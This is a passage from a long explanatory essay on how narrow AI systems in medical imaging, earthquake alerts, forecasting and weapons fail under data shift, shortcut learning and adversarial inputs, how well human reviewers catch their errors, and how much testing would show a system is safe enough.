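Suppose half of the training patients had the disease, and the model gives a new patient a score of 0.5. That score matches the rate of disease in the training data, so the image gives no evidence either way. In a clinic where 5% of patients have the disease, this patient's real chance of disease is therefore 5%. The clinic can make this correction without retraining the model if it can estimate how common the disease is. *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (2023) examined 30 medical imaging tasks and found that such corrections help, but that researchers have paid little attention to the problem.

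The formula no longer works if the images themselves change. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) trained two neural networks on chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), then tested them on images from Stanford Hospital and two hospitals in Hanoi. They measured each network's area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that it scores a randomly chosen image with the condition higher than a randomly chosen image without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

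At Stanford, one network still ranked images for oedema (fluid in the lungs) fairly well, with an AUC of 0.83. But at the threshold chosen on NIH data, its sensitivity fell from 42.4% to 0.8%, or about one case out of 121. The other network detected none. This can happen when all the scores drop by a similar amount, which keeps the images in the same order but leaves almost none above the old threshold.

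Oedema was about eight times as common in the Stanford images as in the NIH ones, but a change in prevalence alone doesn't alter sensitivity, so something else must have changed. Far more of the Stanford X-rays were front-to-back views, which hospitals often use for patients too ill to stand. Radiologists also labelled the Stanford images by consensus, while the NIH labels came from written reports.

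A shift can also happen while the software stays in the same hospital. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* describes a British screening programme in which the software would have called back 48.3% of women at the vendor's threshold. Adjusting the threshold to local images cut the rate to 13.0%, but it roughly tripled after a software upgrade to the X-ray equipment. The programme needed a separate threshold for each version of the equipment's software. New stains and scanners can cause similar problems with blood-cell images.

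The passage of time alone may make a system less accurate. In *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024) tested a COVID-19 model on two sets of X-rays from one institution. Its AUC was 0.76 on the first set but 0.67 on the second, which covered a longer and mostly later period. *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* points out that most evaluations test the software at one site with one machine. Many evaluations therefore could not reveal such problems.

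### Learning the hospital instead of the disease

Training leads a model to rely on any feature that helps predict the label, even if the feature has nothing to do with the disease. Researchers call it shortcut learning when a model relies on a feature that merely accompanies the disease in its training data.

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, studied 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. About 34% of the images from Mount Sinai Hospital showed signs of pneumonia, compared with 1.2% of those from NIH. Ranking the images by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861 for pneumonia.

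A network trained on images from Mount Sinai and NIH scored 0.931 on new images from the two hospitals combined. It scored only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images and 0.733 on the NIH images separately, where recognising the hospital did not help. At the third hospital system, in Indiana, it scored 0.815. Networks could identify an image's hospital more than 99.9% of the time. One clue was the metal markers that show the left or right side of the body, which often appeared in ways specific to each hospital, according to *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models* (2018).

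Zech and colleagues then built training sets in which 5% of patients overall had pneumonia. In one set the rate was 5% at both hospitals, and in others it was 9% at one and 1% at the other. Networks trained on the uneven sets did better on new images from the same two hospitals, but not on images from Indiana. This is stronger evidence than the original comparison because the researchers changed only how the cases were divided between the hospitals.

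Early COVID-19 models had an even easier shortcut. Developers often took their COVID-19 images from one collection and their other images from another, so any difference between the collections predicted the disease perfectly. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020) reports that models trained this way lost half of their predictive performance on images from other hospitals. Swapping the side markers between a COVID-19 image and another image moved each image's score towards the diagnosis that its new marker usually accompanied.

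Taking all the images from one Spanish region didn't solve the problem, but better data can remove at least some shortcuts. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* found telltale differences in sharpness and contrast in one public COVID-19 dataset, and none in three datasets curated by medical professionals. The test looked only for the kinds of shortcut it was designed to detect.

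#### Do newer models still take shortcuts?

A collapsed lung is a useful test case because doctors often treat it with a chest drain, a tube that shows up on an X-ray. A patient with a drain has normally been diagnosed already, so a model that recognises the drain gives the doctor no new information. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which one older network had an AUC of 0.940 on images with drains and 0.770 on those without.

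Many newer models learn from X-rays together with the text of radiologists' reports. Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues (2025) tested six of them in *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays*. Five were better at detecting collapsed lungs when the patients who had them also had drains. Their scores were 0.09 to 0.30 higher in those cases, on a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The sixth, CXR-CLIP, had done no better than guessing on collapsed lungs in another dataset, so its result offers little reassurance.

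Pedersen and colleagues found a much smaller gap (AUC 0.840 with drains and 0.812 without) when they trained a simple classifier on top of one of these models, MedCLIP. However, they also divided the images without collapsed lungs by whether they showed a drain. If every image in a group shows a drain, the drain can't help the model separate sick patients from healthy ones, so a small gap doesn't rule out the shortcut. The labels were also unreliable, as three of five images the researchers inspected had visible drains despite a "no drain" label.

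In *RoentMod*, Cooke, Jung and colleagues (2025) used an image generator to add one disease at a time to normal X-rays. Adding one disease changed the predictions for all the others in all four models they tested, including two large "foundation" models trained for many tasks. Some of these changes may be reasonable, because the generator often enlarged the heart without being instructed to. But an added lung mass shouldn't make a hernia more likely, so at least some of the effect probably comes from shortcuts.

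Newer, general-purpose models may also rely on shortcuts. *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (2026) reports that one such model relied partly on pacemaker wires and heart-monitor leads to judge an X-ray abnormal. It is less clear how much harm this would do in a clinic.

### One fault in several sensors

Engineers often protect a system from false alarms by requiring several sensors to agree. Suppose four sensors each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of a false trigger at any given check. If their errors are independent, the chance that all four trigger falsely together is:

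(1 ÷ 1,000)⁴ = 1 in 1 trillion

Now suppose three of them send data through one link, which fails 1 time in 10,000 and makes all three appear to trigger. A false alarm then needs only the link failure and a false trigger from the fourth sensor:

(1 ÷ 10,000) × (1 ÷ 1,000) = 1 in 10 million

The shared link makes a false alarm 100,000 times as likely as it would be with independent errors. If the system checks once a second, or about 31.5 million times a year, it would raise one false alarm about every 32,000 years with independent errors, but about three a year with the shared link.

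Better sensors would help little. If each one triggered falsely a tenth as often, the chance of a false alert would fall only to 1 in 100 million, because the shared link would still be as likely to fail. Giving every sensor its own link with the same failure rate would reduce the chance to roughly 1 in 700 billion. In the Nevada false alert, three stations shared a communications fault and local noise triggered a fifth. USGS says such noise is common in busy places but rarely strong enough to matter.

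Two AI models can also share a weakness if their developers trained them on the same data. *Medical foundation models converge less under label supervision* (2026) compared 18 models on 2,500 chest X-rays. Agreement between them depended more on which dataset an image came from and the angle of the X-ray than on the patient's condition. A hospital that treats a second model's agreement as independent confirmation may therefore be overconfident.

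### Inputs meant to deceive

An opponent can create unusual inputs on purpose. Decoys and camouflage change what the camera records, and someone with access to a stored image could alter it.

Ordinary test scores don't predict how well a system will resist deliberate disguise, because an opponent can look for the cases it gets wrong. Suppose software misreads 1% of possible disguises. If an opponent tries 100 of them and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. The opponent can then reuse the disguise that worked, if they can find out which one it was.

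Shortcuts make models easier to deceive. The COVID-19 models of DeGrave and colleagues responded to a side marker that no doctor would treat as evidence of disease. A recognition model in a weapon could have a similar weakness if most of its training pictures of military trucks showed them on muddy tracks. It might then classify a civilian truck in mud as military and fail to recognize a military truck on clean tarmac.

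People may not notice altered images either. A radiologist and a trainee judged 93% of the X-rays altered by Cooke and colleagues (745 of 800) to be realistic. That figure may be too high because the readers saw no unaltered images for comparison. The researchers also made the images to test models, not to deceive anyone. Still, a hospital probably shouldn't rely on its staff to spot a falsified scan by eye. There seem to be no public figures on how often decoys fool weapons software in combat.

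### When use changes the data

An earthquake alert can disrupt the system's measurements by making people pick up the phones it uses as sensors. This may be one reason why Google's system underestimated a Marmara aftershock. Mousavi and colleagues also point to lingering waves from the main earthquake, so it is unclear how much it mattered that people moved their phones.

In medicine, a system can affect the records that developers later use to judge or retrain it. Suppose 100 patients have a disease and the software flags 80 of them. If doctors do further tests only on those 80, the records will show only 80 cases, all detected by the software. The software's sensitivity will appear to be 100% when it is really 80%. A new model trained on those records would learn to treat the other 20 patients as healthy.

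Flood warnings can have the opposite effect. If a dam operator releases water early because of a forecast, this may prevent the flood and make the forecast look like a false alarm. To avoid both errors, someone has to record what people did in response and check at least a sample of the cases the system did not flag.

### What an average can hide

An average gives every case the same weight, however much harm an error would do. In the NIH test images that Pedersen and colleagues used, 1,692 of the 2,665 collapsed lungs had drains. Suppose a model detects 90% of those and only 50% of the rest. Its overall sensitivity would be about 75%, but it would detect only 50% of the undiagnosed collapsed lungs in patients arriving at hospital, because those patients have no drain.

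Similarly, at Stanford, the network detected one in 121 oedema cases, but its average AUC across eight findings fell just from 0.857 to 0.824. A hospital that looked only at this average would think the software had adapted quite well. In the Marmara earthquake, 90% of the people due a warning were in areas that could receive one in time, but the stronger "Take Action" alert missed almost everyone who should have received it. A storm model can also be very accurate on average but forecast winds that are too weak in the few storms that matter most.

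Publishing separate results for the dangerous cases would help, but there are often too few of these cases to measure performance precisely. The Stanford images included only 16 collapsed lungs. If a model detected 12 of them, its true sensitivity could plausibly be from about 50% to 90%.

### Detecting unfamiliar cases, retraining and local testing

Some software can refer inputs to a person when they are unlike its training data, as CytoDiffusion can with unusual blood cells. This safeguard helps less with shortcuts, because an X-ray showing a chest drain resembles the training data.

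A model's confidence scores can also help identify results that are likely to be wrong, but only modestly. When Chapagai and colleagues kept the half of one network's findings with the highest confidence scores, the share of false alarms among the Hanoi images fell from 56.6% to 42.1%. By their counts, this also discarded about a third of the network's correct findings.

Heatmaps, which highlight the parts of an image that influenced the result, helped even less. Adding information from them to an error detector set up on NIH data never improved detection by more than about 0.01 on the AUC scale, and made it worse for one network in Hanoi. Readjusting the detector with local labels improved detection of missed findings by 0.02 to 0.05 in some cases but didn't help detect false alarms. Heatmaps for wrong findings were usually as plausible as those for correct ones, since both tended to point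 to the chest. The heatmaps changed between hospitals, so they might reveal that the data had shifted, but not whether the results had become less reliable.

Retraining can correct a known weakness. When Cooke and colleagues added their altered X-rays to a model's training data, its AUC rose by 3 to 19% on data from the sources used to build the model and the image generator. On data from elsewhere, it rose by 1 to 11% for five of the six diseases. But each altered image had only one intended disease, and the retrained model reported a second disease too rarely. Bouaziz, Chebouba and Himeur (2026) found in *What Do Medical Vision-Language Models Learn in Radiology?* that removing clues to an image's origin can also discard useful information. Their most effective method of removing such clues also reduced accuracy the most. A retrained model needs testing again, because its earlier results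 were measured before the model changed.

Testing on local data is the most direct remedy, and Chapagai and colleagues recommend resetting thresholds on a local sample before use. The sample may need to be large. In a British breast screening study, *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, the developer set the threshold using 10,000 cases from each centre. That is plenty for estimating how many women the software would call back, but each sample would include only about 75 cancers at the detection rate in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, about 7.5 per 1,000 women. If the software detected 60 of those 75 cancers, its true sensitivity could be anywhere from about 70% to 87%.

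Even a good test at a new hospital can miss a shortcut that works equally well there. DeGrave and colleagues found that their networks could also identify a patient's sex and the angle of the image in X-rays from other hospitals. If either is linked to the disease in both places, the model will pass the test for the wrong reason.

For the most dangerous cases, there may be no local sample to test on. An earthquake service can't collect hundreds of local magnitude 7.8 earthquakes, and an army can't confirm in advance what every vehicle on a road behind enemy lines is. Engineers then have to rely on simulations or data from elsewhere, which may differ from the real event in unknown ways.

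## Can human review catch the machine's errors?

Testing can't find every error, so many organisations have a person review the system's output before it takes effect. The reviewer can confirm, change or stop the output. Human review helps only if the reviewer notices the error and can still do something about it.

### What a reviewer needs

The framework in *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) requires a reviewer to understand when to act and have enough control to do so. That takes time, skill and the authority to overrule the machine. The reviewer also needs information from outside the machine to check its output against.

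Errors must also be frequent enough to keep the reviewer looking for them. If software misreads one slide in 500, a technologist who reviews 50 slides a day will see one error every two working weeks on average. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked volunteers to search cluttered pictures for tools, much as airport staff search X-rays of bags. The volunteers missed about 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but about 30% when only one picture in 100 did. So as software gets more accurate, people may become worse at catching the errors that remain.

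| | Terminal guidance | Earthquake alerts | Storm forecasts | Blood cells and mammograms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Seconds | None before the alert | Hours to days | Minutes or more |
| Independent information | Often little beyond the drone's own video | None in time | Satellite images and rival models | The original slide, earlier images, other tests |
| Skill | Varies widely between pilots | No reviewer before the alert | High, with regular feedback | Usually high, but may fade |
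| Authority to overrule | Ends when the link is lost | Only to cancel afterwards | Full | Full |
| Errors frequent enough to keep attention | Probably | No | Yes | Serious ones may be too rare |

Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed review can create an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the power to do so. Earthquake alerts and jammed drones clearly fail some of the conditions for effective review. Medical imaging meets most of them, so experiments with radiologists show how well review works in fairly good circumstances.

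### Wrong suggestions on mammograms

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on the standard scale of suspicion for breast cancer. The radiologists believed a new AI system was suggesting a rating for each image, but *Augmentation or erosion?* explains that the researchers had simulated the system. The researchers made the first 10 suggestions correct to build trust, then made 12 of the remaining 40 wrong.

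| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced radiologists got fewer than half the images right when the suggestion was wrong. The gap overstates the harm somewhat, because it compares wrong suggestions with right ones rather than with no suggestion. A wrong rating also doesn't always change a patient's care, since neighbouring ratings can lead to the same treatment. The radiologists also knew that no patient depended on their answers. On the other hand, 30% of the later suggestions were wrong, which gave the radiologists many chances to become suspicious. They might trust a more accurate system more and so be less likely to catch its errors.

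*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports a later experiment in which nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without AI marks for aneurysms (weak, bulging spots in an artery). On scans where the software marked something harmless, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the marks, but in only 7 of 30 with them. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both times. Experience seems to have protected them better than it protected the mammogram readers, but 30 readings per group are too few to be confident.

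Warning people that the software makes mistakes doesn't solve the problem. The review *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* describes a chest X-ray experiment in which clinicians followed wrong advice even after researchers told them the system was unreliable.

#### Hiding or explaining the machine's opinion

Explanations from software don't consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong answers, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education. The review also reports that people defer to software more when its output is harder to check. A mark on an image that a doctor can inspect in seconds may therefore be a better safeguard than a long explanation. Dratsch's team has suggested showing the probability behind each output and making radiologists feel accountable for their decisions,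 according to The ASCO Post. The mammogram experiment didn't test these proposals.

Another approach is to hide the machine's reading until the person has recorded their own. Fogliato and colleagues (2022) tried this with 19 veterinary radiologists reading X-rays. Those who had to record a provisional answer first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. They were also less likely to ask a colleague for a second opinion when they disagreed with the AI.

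Seeing the AI's opinion after forming their own can also make people more confident without good reason. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, trainee radiologists reassessed their mammogram readings after seeing the AI's. When they changed their confidence but not their rating, the main reason they gave was that they trusted the AI more than their first judgement.

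Telling reviewers that an opinion came from AI may help them catch its errors. In an experiment by Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (*Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, 2026), radiologists gave second opinions on mammograms that software had already read. They corrected the software in 19.1% of cases when they knew the first opinion came from AI, and in 13.6% when they didn't.

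### Does working with AI weaken a doctor's own skill?

People who use software every day may get out of practice at working without it. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, looked for this effect at four Polish clinics. In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The clinics introduced software that marks suspicious spots on the live video, then switched it on or off depending on the date.

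The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the software arrived with those done without it in the three months after. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) after. The 95% confidence interval for the difference was 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

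This was an observational study, so anything else that changed when the AI was introduced could have caused the fall. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, the AI researcher Venet Osmani notes that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 once those done with AI are included. Busier doctors may have been more tired or rushed. Osmani also doubts that doctors with an average of 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggests that they had changed their habits instead. The doctors also found about as many advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, per examination as before (0.063, compared with 0.062).

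In a letter about the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that doctors may have moved their attention to other parts of the job, and that this shift is harmful only if nobody maintains the old skill. They recommend regular practice with the AI switched off and separate records of how well doctors perform with and without it. Budzyń and two colleagues replied that they had designed their study to generate hypotheses, not to provide definitive conclusions.

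A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill after doctors stopped using AI. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of patients before they used AI and in 27.2% after they stopped. For inexperienced doctors, the figures were 31.9% and 36.3%. Neither change was statistically significant.

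Both studies may be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped, so the effect could be temporary. The Norwegian trial also excluded polyps under 5 millimetres, and the Polish doctors' steady record on advanced adenomas suggests they may have missed mainly small growths. A temporary lapse in attention therefore seems more likely than a lasting loss of skill. But even a temporary lapse matters if the software breaks down in a clinic that uses it every day, because the doctors there would be in the same position as those in Poland.

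### The Patriot shootings of 2003

A Patriot battery is a ground-based air defence unit with a radar, a computer and missiles. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft. The computer classified radar tracks using rules that people had programmed, not machine learning, but the crews had to decide whether to believe its labels, as they would with a learned model.

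On 22 March 2003, a British Tornado jet was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery began tracking it. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the official British inquiry. The battery's screen showed the jet as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, flying straight at the battery. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide. The battery sent the aircraft a coded identification friend or foe (IFF) radio signal, which friendly aircraft answer automatically. No answer came, so the crew fired, killing both men on board the jet.

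The computer's criteria for a hostile missile included the lack of an IFF response as well as the flight path, so the missing response was not a second, separate piece of evidence. The Tornado's IFF had a fault, probably in its power supply, that the two men in the cockpit didn't know about. The fault contributed to the computer's error and also misled the people checking it.

The crew had few other ways to check. Nobody had loaded the codes for a second, unencrypted type of IFF. The crew's communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so it relied on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and lacked the wider picture of the airspace. The inquiry concluded that a better picture would probably have helped the crew recognise a friendly aircraft.

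The inquiry found many contributing causes. The programmed criteria were too broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles from around the world, not just those Iraq was known to have. The crew had followed the rules for self-defence. The Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, fire early and trust the system, and had given them little practice at spotting false alarms. If this crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed.

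Eleven days later, a Patriot shot down an American F/A-18 returning to the aircraft carrier Kitty Hawk, killing its pilot, Nathan White (The Register, 2004). This time the system had misidentified the aircraft as a ballistic missile.

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defence secretary, examined how Patriots performed throughout the invasion. The Patriots fired at all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and probably destroyed every one. They also shot down two allied aircraft, so 2 of these 11 targets were friendly. Allied aircraft flew about 41,000 missions in the same skies, which means the Patriots shot down about one flight in 20,000. The board found that the system's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks but was poorly suited to skies full of friendly aircraft. It recommended giving operators more control, along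 with new software, displays and training.

More control would have helped only if the operators also had the skill to use it. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), Patriot officers had concentrated on ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to track everything else in the air had "atrophied".

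### Approving a strike that nobody can stop

Unlike the Patriot crew, who could have waited, a drone pilot cannot call off the attack if jamming cuts the link after the pilot locks on to a target. The pilot has approved one object in one picture, and the approval now depends on predictions that the software will keep tracking the object and that nobody else will come too close.

These predictions get riskier as the unsupervised flight gets longer. A drone takes about 18 seconds to cover its last 500 metres, and in that time a car at 60 kilometres an hour can travel 300 metres. If the drone flies unsupervised for 3 kilometres, the car can travel 1.8 kilometres before the drone arrives.

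Militaries already use weapons they can't recall, such as ordinary artillery shells, but a tracker adds the risk that the weapon will switch to another object on the way. Engineers could program the drone to abandon its attack when the software detects that it has lost the target. That wouldn't help if the software followed the wrong vehicle without detecting the mistake.

An operator who sends a drone to search a map square approves even less if the drone then attacks without further confirmation. Whatever legal standard of human control applies, the useful review has to happen before launch, when someone can still ask how many civilians are likely to be in the square.

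### Reviewing forecasts and warnings

Hurricane forecasters have good conditions for reviewing the models' forecasts, but they improve on them only in some respects. In 2025 they predicted Hurricane Melissa's winds better than every model up to four days ahead, but they did not beat DeepMind's model on short-range forecasts of Atlantic storm tracks. They should probably depart from the best model mainly in situations where their past changes have improved forecasts.

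Nobody can review an earthquake alert before it goes out, so people have to review the system instead of each alert. Gaube and colleagues call this systemic oversight, in which people look for patterns in the results and then redesign or retrain the system. Google's engineers did this when they revised their algorithm after the 2023 earthquakes in Türkiye, and the USGS is doing it after the false alert in Nevada. Such review can keep an error from happening again, but it can't help the people who got the first bad warning.

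#### Do people ignore warnings after false alerts?

False alerts may make people less likely to act on the next warning. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared parts of the United States with different rates of false tornado warnings between 1986 and 2004. Tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas with higher rates, after the researchers adjusted for other differences. An increase of one standard deviation in the share of false warnings was associated with 12 to 29% more expected deaths. The most obvious explanation is that people ignored the warnings, but the study doesn't prove this.

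Dow and Cutter (1998) found a much smaller effect after hurricane evacuations. In 1996, officials told people on the South Carolina coast to leave because of Hurricane Bertha, which then struck North Carolina. When Hurricane Fran approached about two months later, the earlier false alarm had little influence on whether people left.

The difference may come from how often the false alarms happened and what other information people could get. Around three-quarters of American tornado warnings in that period were false, so people had many chances to lose trust. One unnecessary evacuation gives people much less reason to distrust warnings, and they have days to follow the next storm on the news. Completely false earthquake alerts have been rare so far, which makes them more like the single evacuation. But an earthquake alert gives people only seconds, so anyone who waits for confirmation loses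 most of its benefit. It would therefore be risky to assume that the public would tolerate frequent false earthquake alerts.

### When review makes results better

Reviewers can also introduce errors by overruling a machine that was right. Suppose the machine is wrong in a share e of cases. The reviewer corrects a share c of its wrong answers and spoils a share w of its right ones. Then:

Errors after review = e × (1 − c) + (1 − e) × w

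Review reduces errors only if e × c is larger than (1 − e) × w, where e is the machine's error rate, c is the share of its errors that the reviewer catches, and w is the share of its right answers that the reviewer changes to wrong ones. If the machine is wrong 1% of the time and the reviewer catches half of those errors, review adds more errors than it removes once the reviewer spoils more than about 0.5% of the right answers.

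Sossavi and colleagues' experiment gives measured values for this formula. Four radiologists gave second opinions on mammograms from 220 women, after seeing a first opinion from either the software or another radiologist. The first opinion was wrong in 446 of 1,760 readings. The second readers corrected 213 of these (48%) but changed 68 of the 1,314 correct readings to wrong ones (5%), so accuracy rose from about 75% to 83%. At those rates, the second readers would have made the results worse if the first opinion had been right more than about 90% of the time, though in practice they would probably overrule a more accurate first reader less often. The formula also gives equal weight to false alarms and missed cancers, which few patients would accept.

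The odds that the second readers would overturn a wrong opinion were about twice as high when it came from AI as when it came from a colleague. One of the researchers works for the software's maker, but the result suggests that automation bias isn't inevitable. Unlike Dratsch's volunteers, these radiologists had received a summary of the system's common errors.

*Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* examined arbitration on a larger scale, in the NHS. If clinics had called back every woman flagged by either the software or the first reader, specificity would have been 88.2%. Arbitration raised it to 96.8%, which spared roughly 3,900 women an unnecessary recall. But it also meant that clinics would have called back about 117 fewer women with cancer.

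The arbitrators overruled the software on 93 women whom it had correctly flagged. In 36 of the 84 cases where the researchers knew the cancer's location, the software had marked the wrong place, so the arbitrators had good reason to reject its evidence. In another 24, it had marked only the cancer. Most of the 93 cancers were found only later, 28 between screenings and 52 at the next screening, so some may have been very hard for a person to see at the time.

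Much of the favourable evidence from breast screening can't show whether people improve on the software. The Danish and German figures in *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* compare radiologists who used AI with those who didn't. They suggest AI helps radiologists, but a test of human review would also need results for the AI alone.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined the results of 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people and AI together did worse than whichever was better alone. They tended to do better than either alone when people were more accurate than the AI, perhaps because people could then tell when to trust it.

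In a simulation with stored German mammograms, Leibig and colleagues (2022) found that software and a radiologist were more accurate together than either was alone. The software decided the cases in which it was confident, 63% of the total, and passed the rest to the radiologist. Although the software alone was less accurate than the average radiologist, the combination's sensitivity was 2.6 percentage points higher than the radiologist's, and its specificity was 1.0 point higher. Some of the researchers worked for the software's maker, and a simulation can't show how radiologists would behave if they saw only the difficult cases. But this arrangement gives reviewers more time for each case, and they would see difficult cases often enough to stay alert.

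## How much evidence would show that a system is safe enough?

Human reviewers miss some errors, so the machine's own failure rate still matters. Suppose a system has the same chance p of failing on every trial, and the trials are independent. The chance that it gets through n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. If a high value of p would produce such a clean run less than 5% of the time, a tester who sees one can reasonably rule that value out. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives:

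Highest plausible failure rate ≈ 3 ÷ n

If a system completes n independent trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n. The 3 is a rounded value of −ln 0.05, which is 2.996. A tester therefore needs about 300 trials without a failure to show that the rate is below 1 in 100, and about 30,000 to show that it is below 1 in 10,000. If one failure occurs, the second figure rises to about 47,000.

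The most frequently quoted requirement for critical systems in airliners is much stricter, at less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. By the same formula, showing that a system meets it would take 3 billion hours of failure-free testing, or about 340,000 years.

### The limits of testing software

Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, worked through a similar case at NASA. Their target was a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a 10-hour flight, which is ten times stricter than a one-in-a-billion chance per hour. A system that just met it would run for an average of 1.14 million years before its first failure. With 10,000 copies tested at once, the first failure would still take an average of 114 years to appear.

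Fixing bugs during the test doesn't help enough, because the common bugs appear first and the remaining ones take increasingly long to find. In a command and control system discussed in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993), total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th and 130th failures, but the estimated average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold.

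They also calculated what someone with no other knowledge of a program should expect after it has run for t₀ hours without failing:

Chance of no failure in the next t hours = t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t)

A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has a 50% chance of running for another 1,000 without failing, but only a 9% chance of running for another 10,000. Someone with good reasons to trust the program from the start could be more confident, but those reasons also need evidence, and a developer's record rarely provides enough. If a company's last 10 products all met their targets, the next one has an 11 in 12 chance of meeting its own, by a similar calculation.

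Systems that handle few inputs are an exception if engineers can test them much faster than real time. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the million-year test would take 1.3 years instead. A computer can also run a blood-cell model on a million stored images quickly, but experts have to label each image with the right answer, and that limits the test more than computing time does.

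Most uses of narrow AI also don't need a one-in-a-billion failure rate. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of robotic surgery, where a moderately dependable robot could reduce the risk because human surgeons fail fairly often. If technologists miss 5% of some abnormality, software that misses 2% could be an improvement, and a test with a few hundred cases could show it. The number of uses matters too, because even a fatal error rate of 1 in 10,000 would mean 100 deaths a year in a service that handles a million cases a year.

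### When the next case is unlike the test

The formula holds only if the test cases are a fair sample of future ones. An opponent can choose future cases that differ from the test cases, so a test with no errors on 30,000 ordinary vehicles puts no limit on how often a drone's software will fail against a new kind of camouflage.

When an event is rare, even a large test includes few examples of it. Suppose one blood smear in 1,000 contains blasts, the immature cells that can indicate leukaemia. A test on 30,000 smears would include about 30 with blasts. Even if the software flagged all 30, its true miss rate could be as high as 10%. Thousands of cells from one slide also aren't thousands of independent trials, because they share a patient, a stain and a scanner.

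An update changes the system itself. Littlewood and Strigini point out that even a bug fix can introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much worse this could make the program. If a laboratory reads 2,000 smears a month and gets a new model every month, a perfect record for one version shows only that its failure rate is below about 0.15%. Earlier versions' records are relevant only if someone can show that the updates didn't change the behaviour that matters.

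### Safety cases

Engineers who can't test a system for long enough often write a safety case. This is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. The main claim might be that a laboratory can safely use a certain program to screen smears. The engineers divide this claim into narrower ones, such as "the software works on all our scanners", until they can support each with evidence such as a test result or a design document. They also record the assumptions behind each claim. Jia, Verrill and colleagues (2025), in *A deployment safety case for AI-assisted prostate cancer diagnosis*, note that safety cases are mandatory in Britain's defence, nuclear and railway sectors.

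A safety case still needs enough test evidence to support the failure rate it claims. Littlewood and Strigini found that combining a failure-free test with a developer's good record increases confidence, but not dramatically. However, developers can use a safety case to explain how the rest of the system makes up for the model's errors, so that the model itself doesn't need such a low failure rate.

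AMLAS, a method from the University of York, applies this approach to machine learning. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) set out its six stages, and *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) updated them. AMLAS mainly covers models that developers train on labelled examples before use.

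### The six stages, applied to leukaemia cells

Suppose a laboratory wants software that flags smears with possible blasts for a technologist to review. The example and its numbers are invented, but the stages come from AMLAS.

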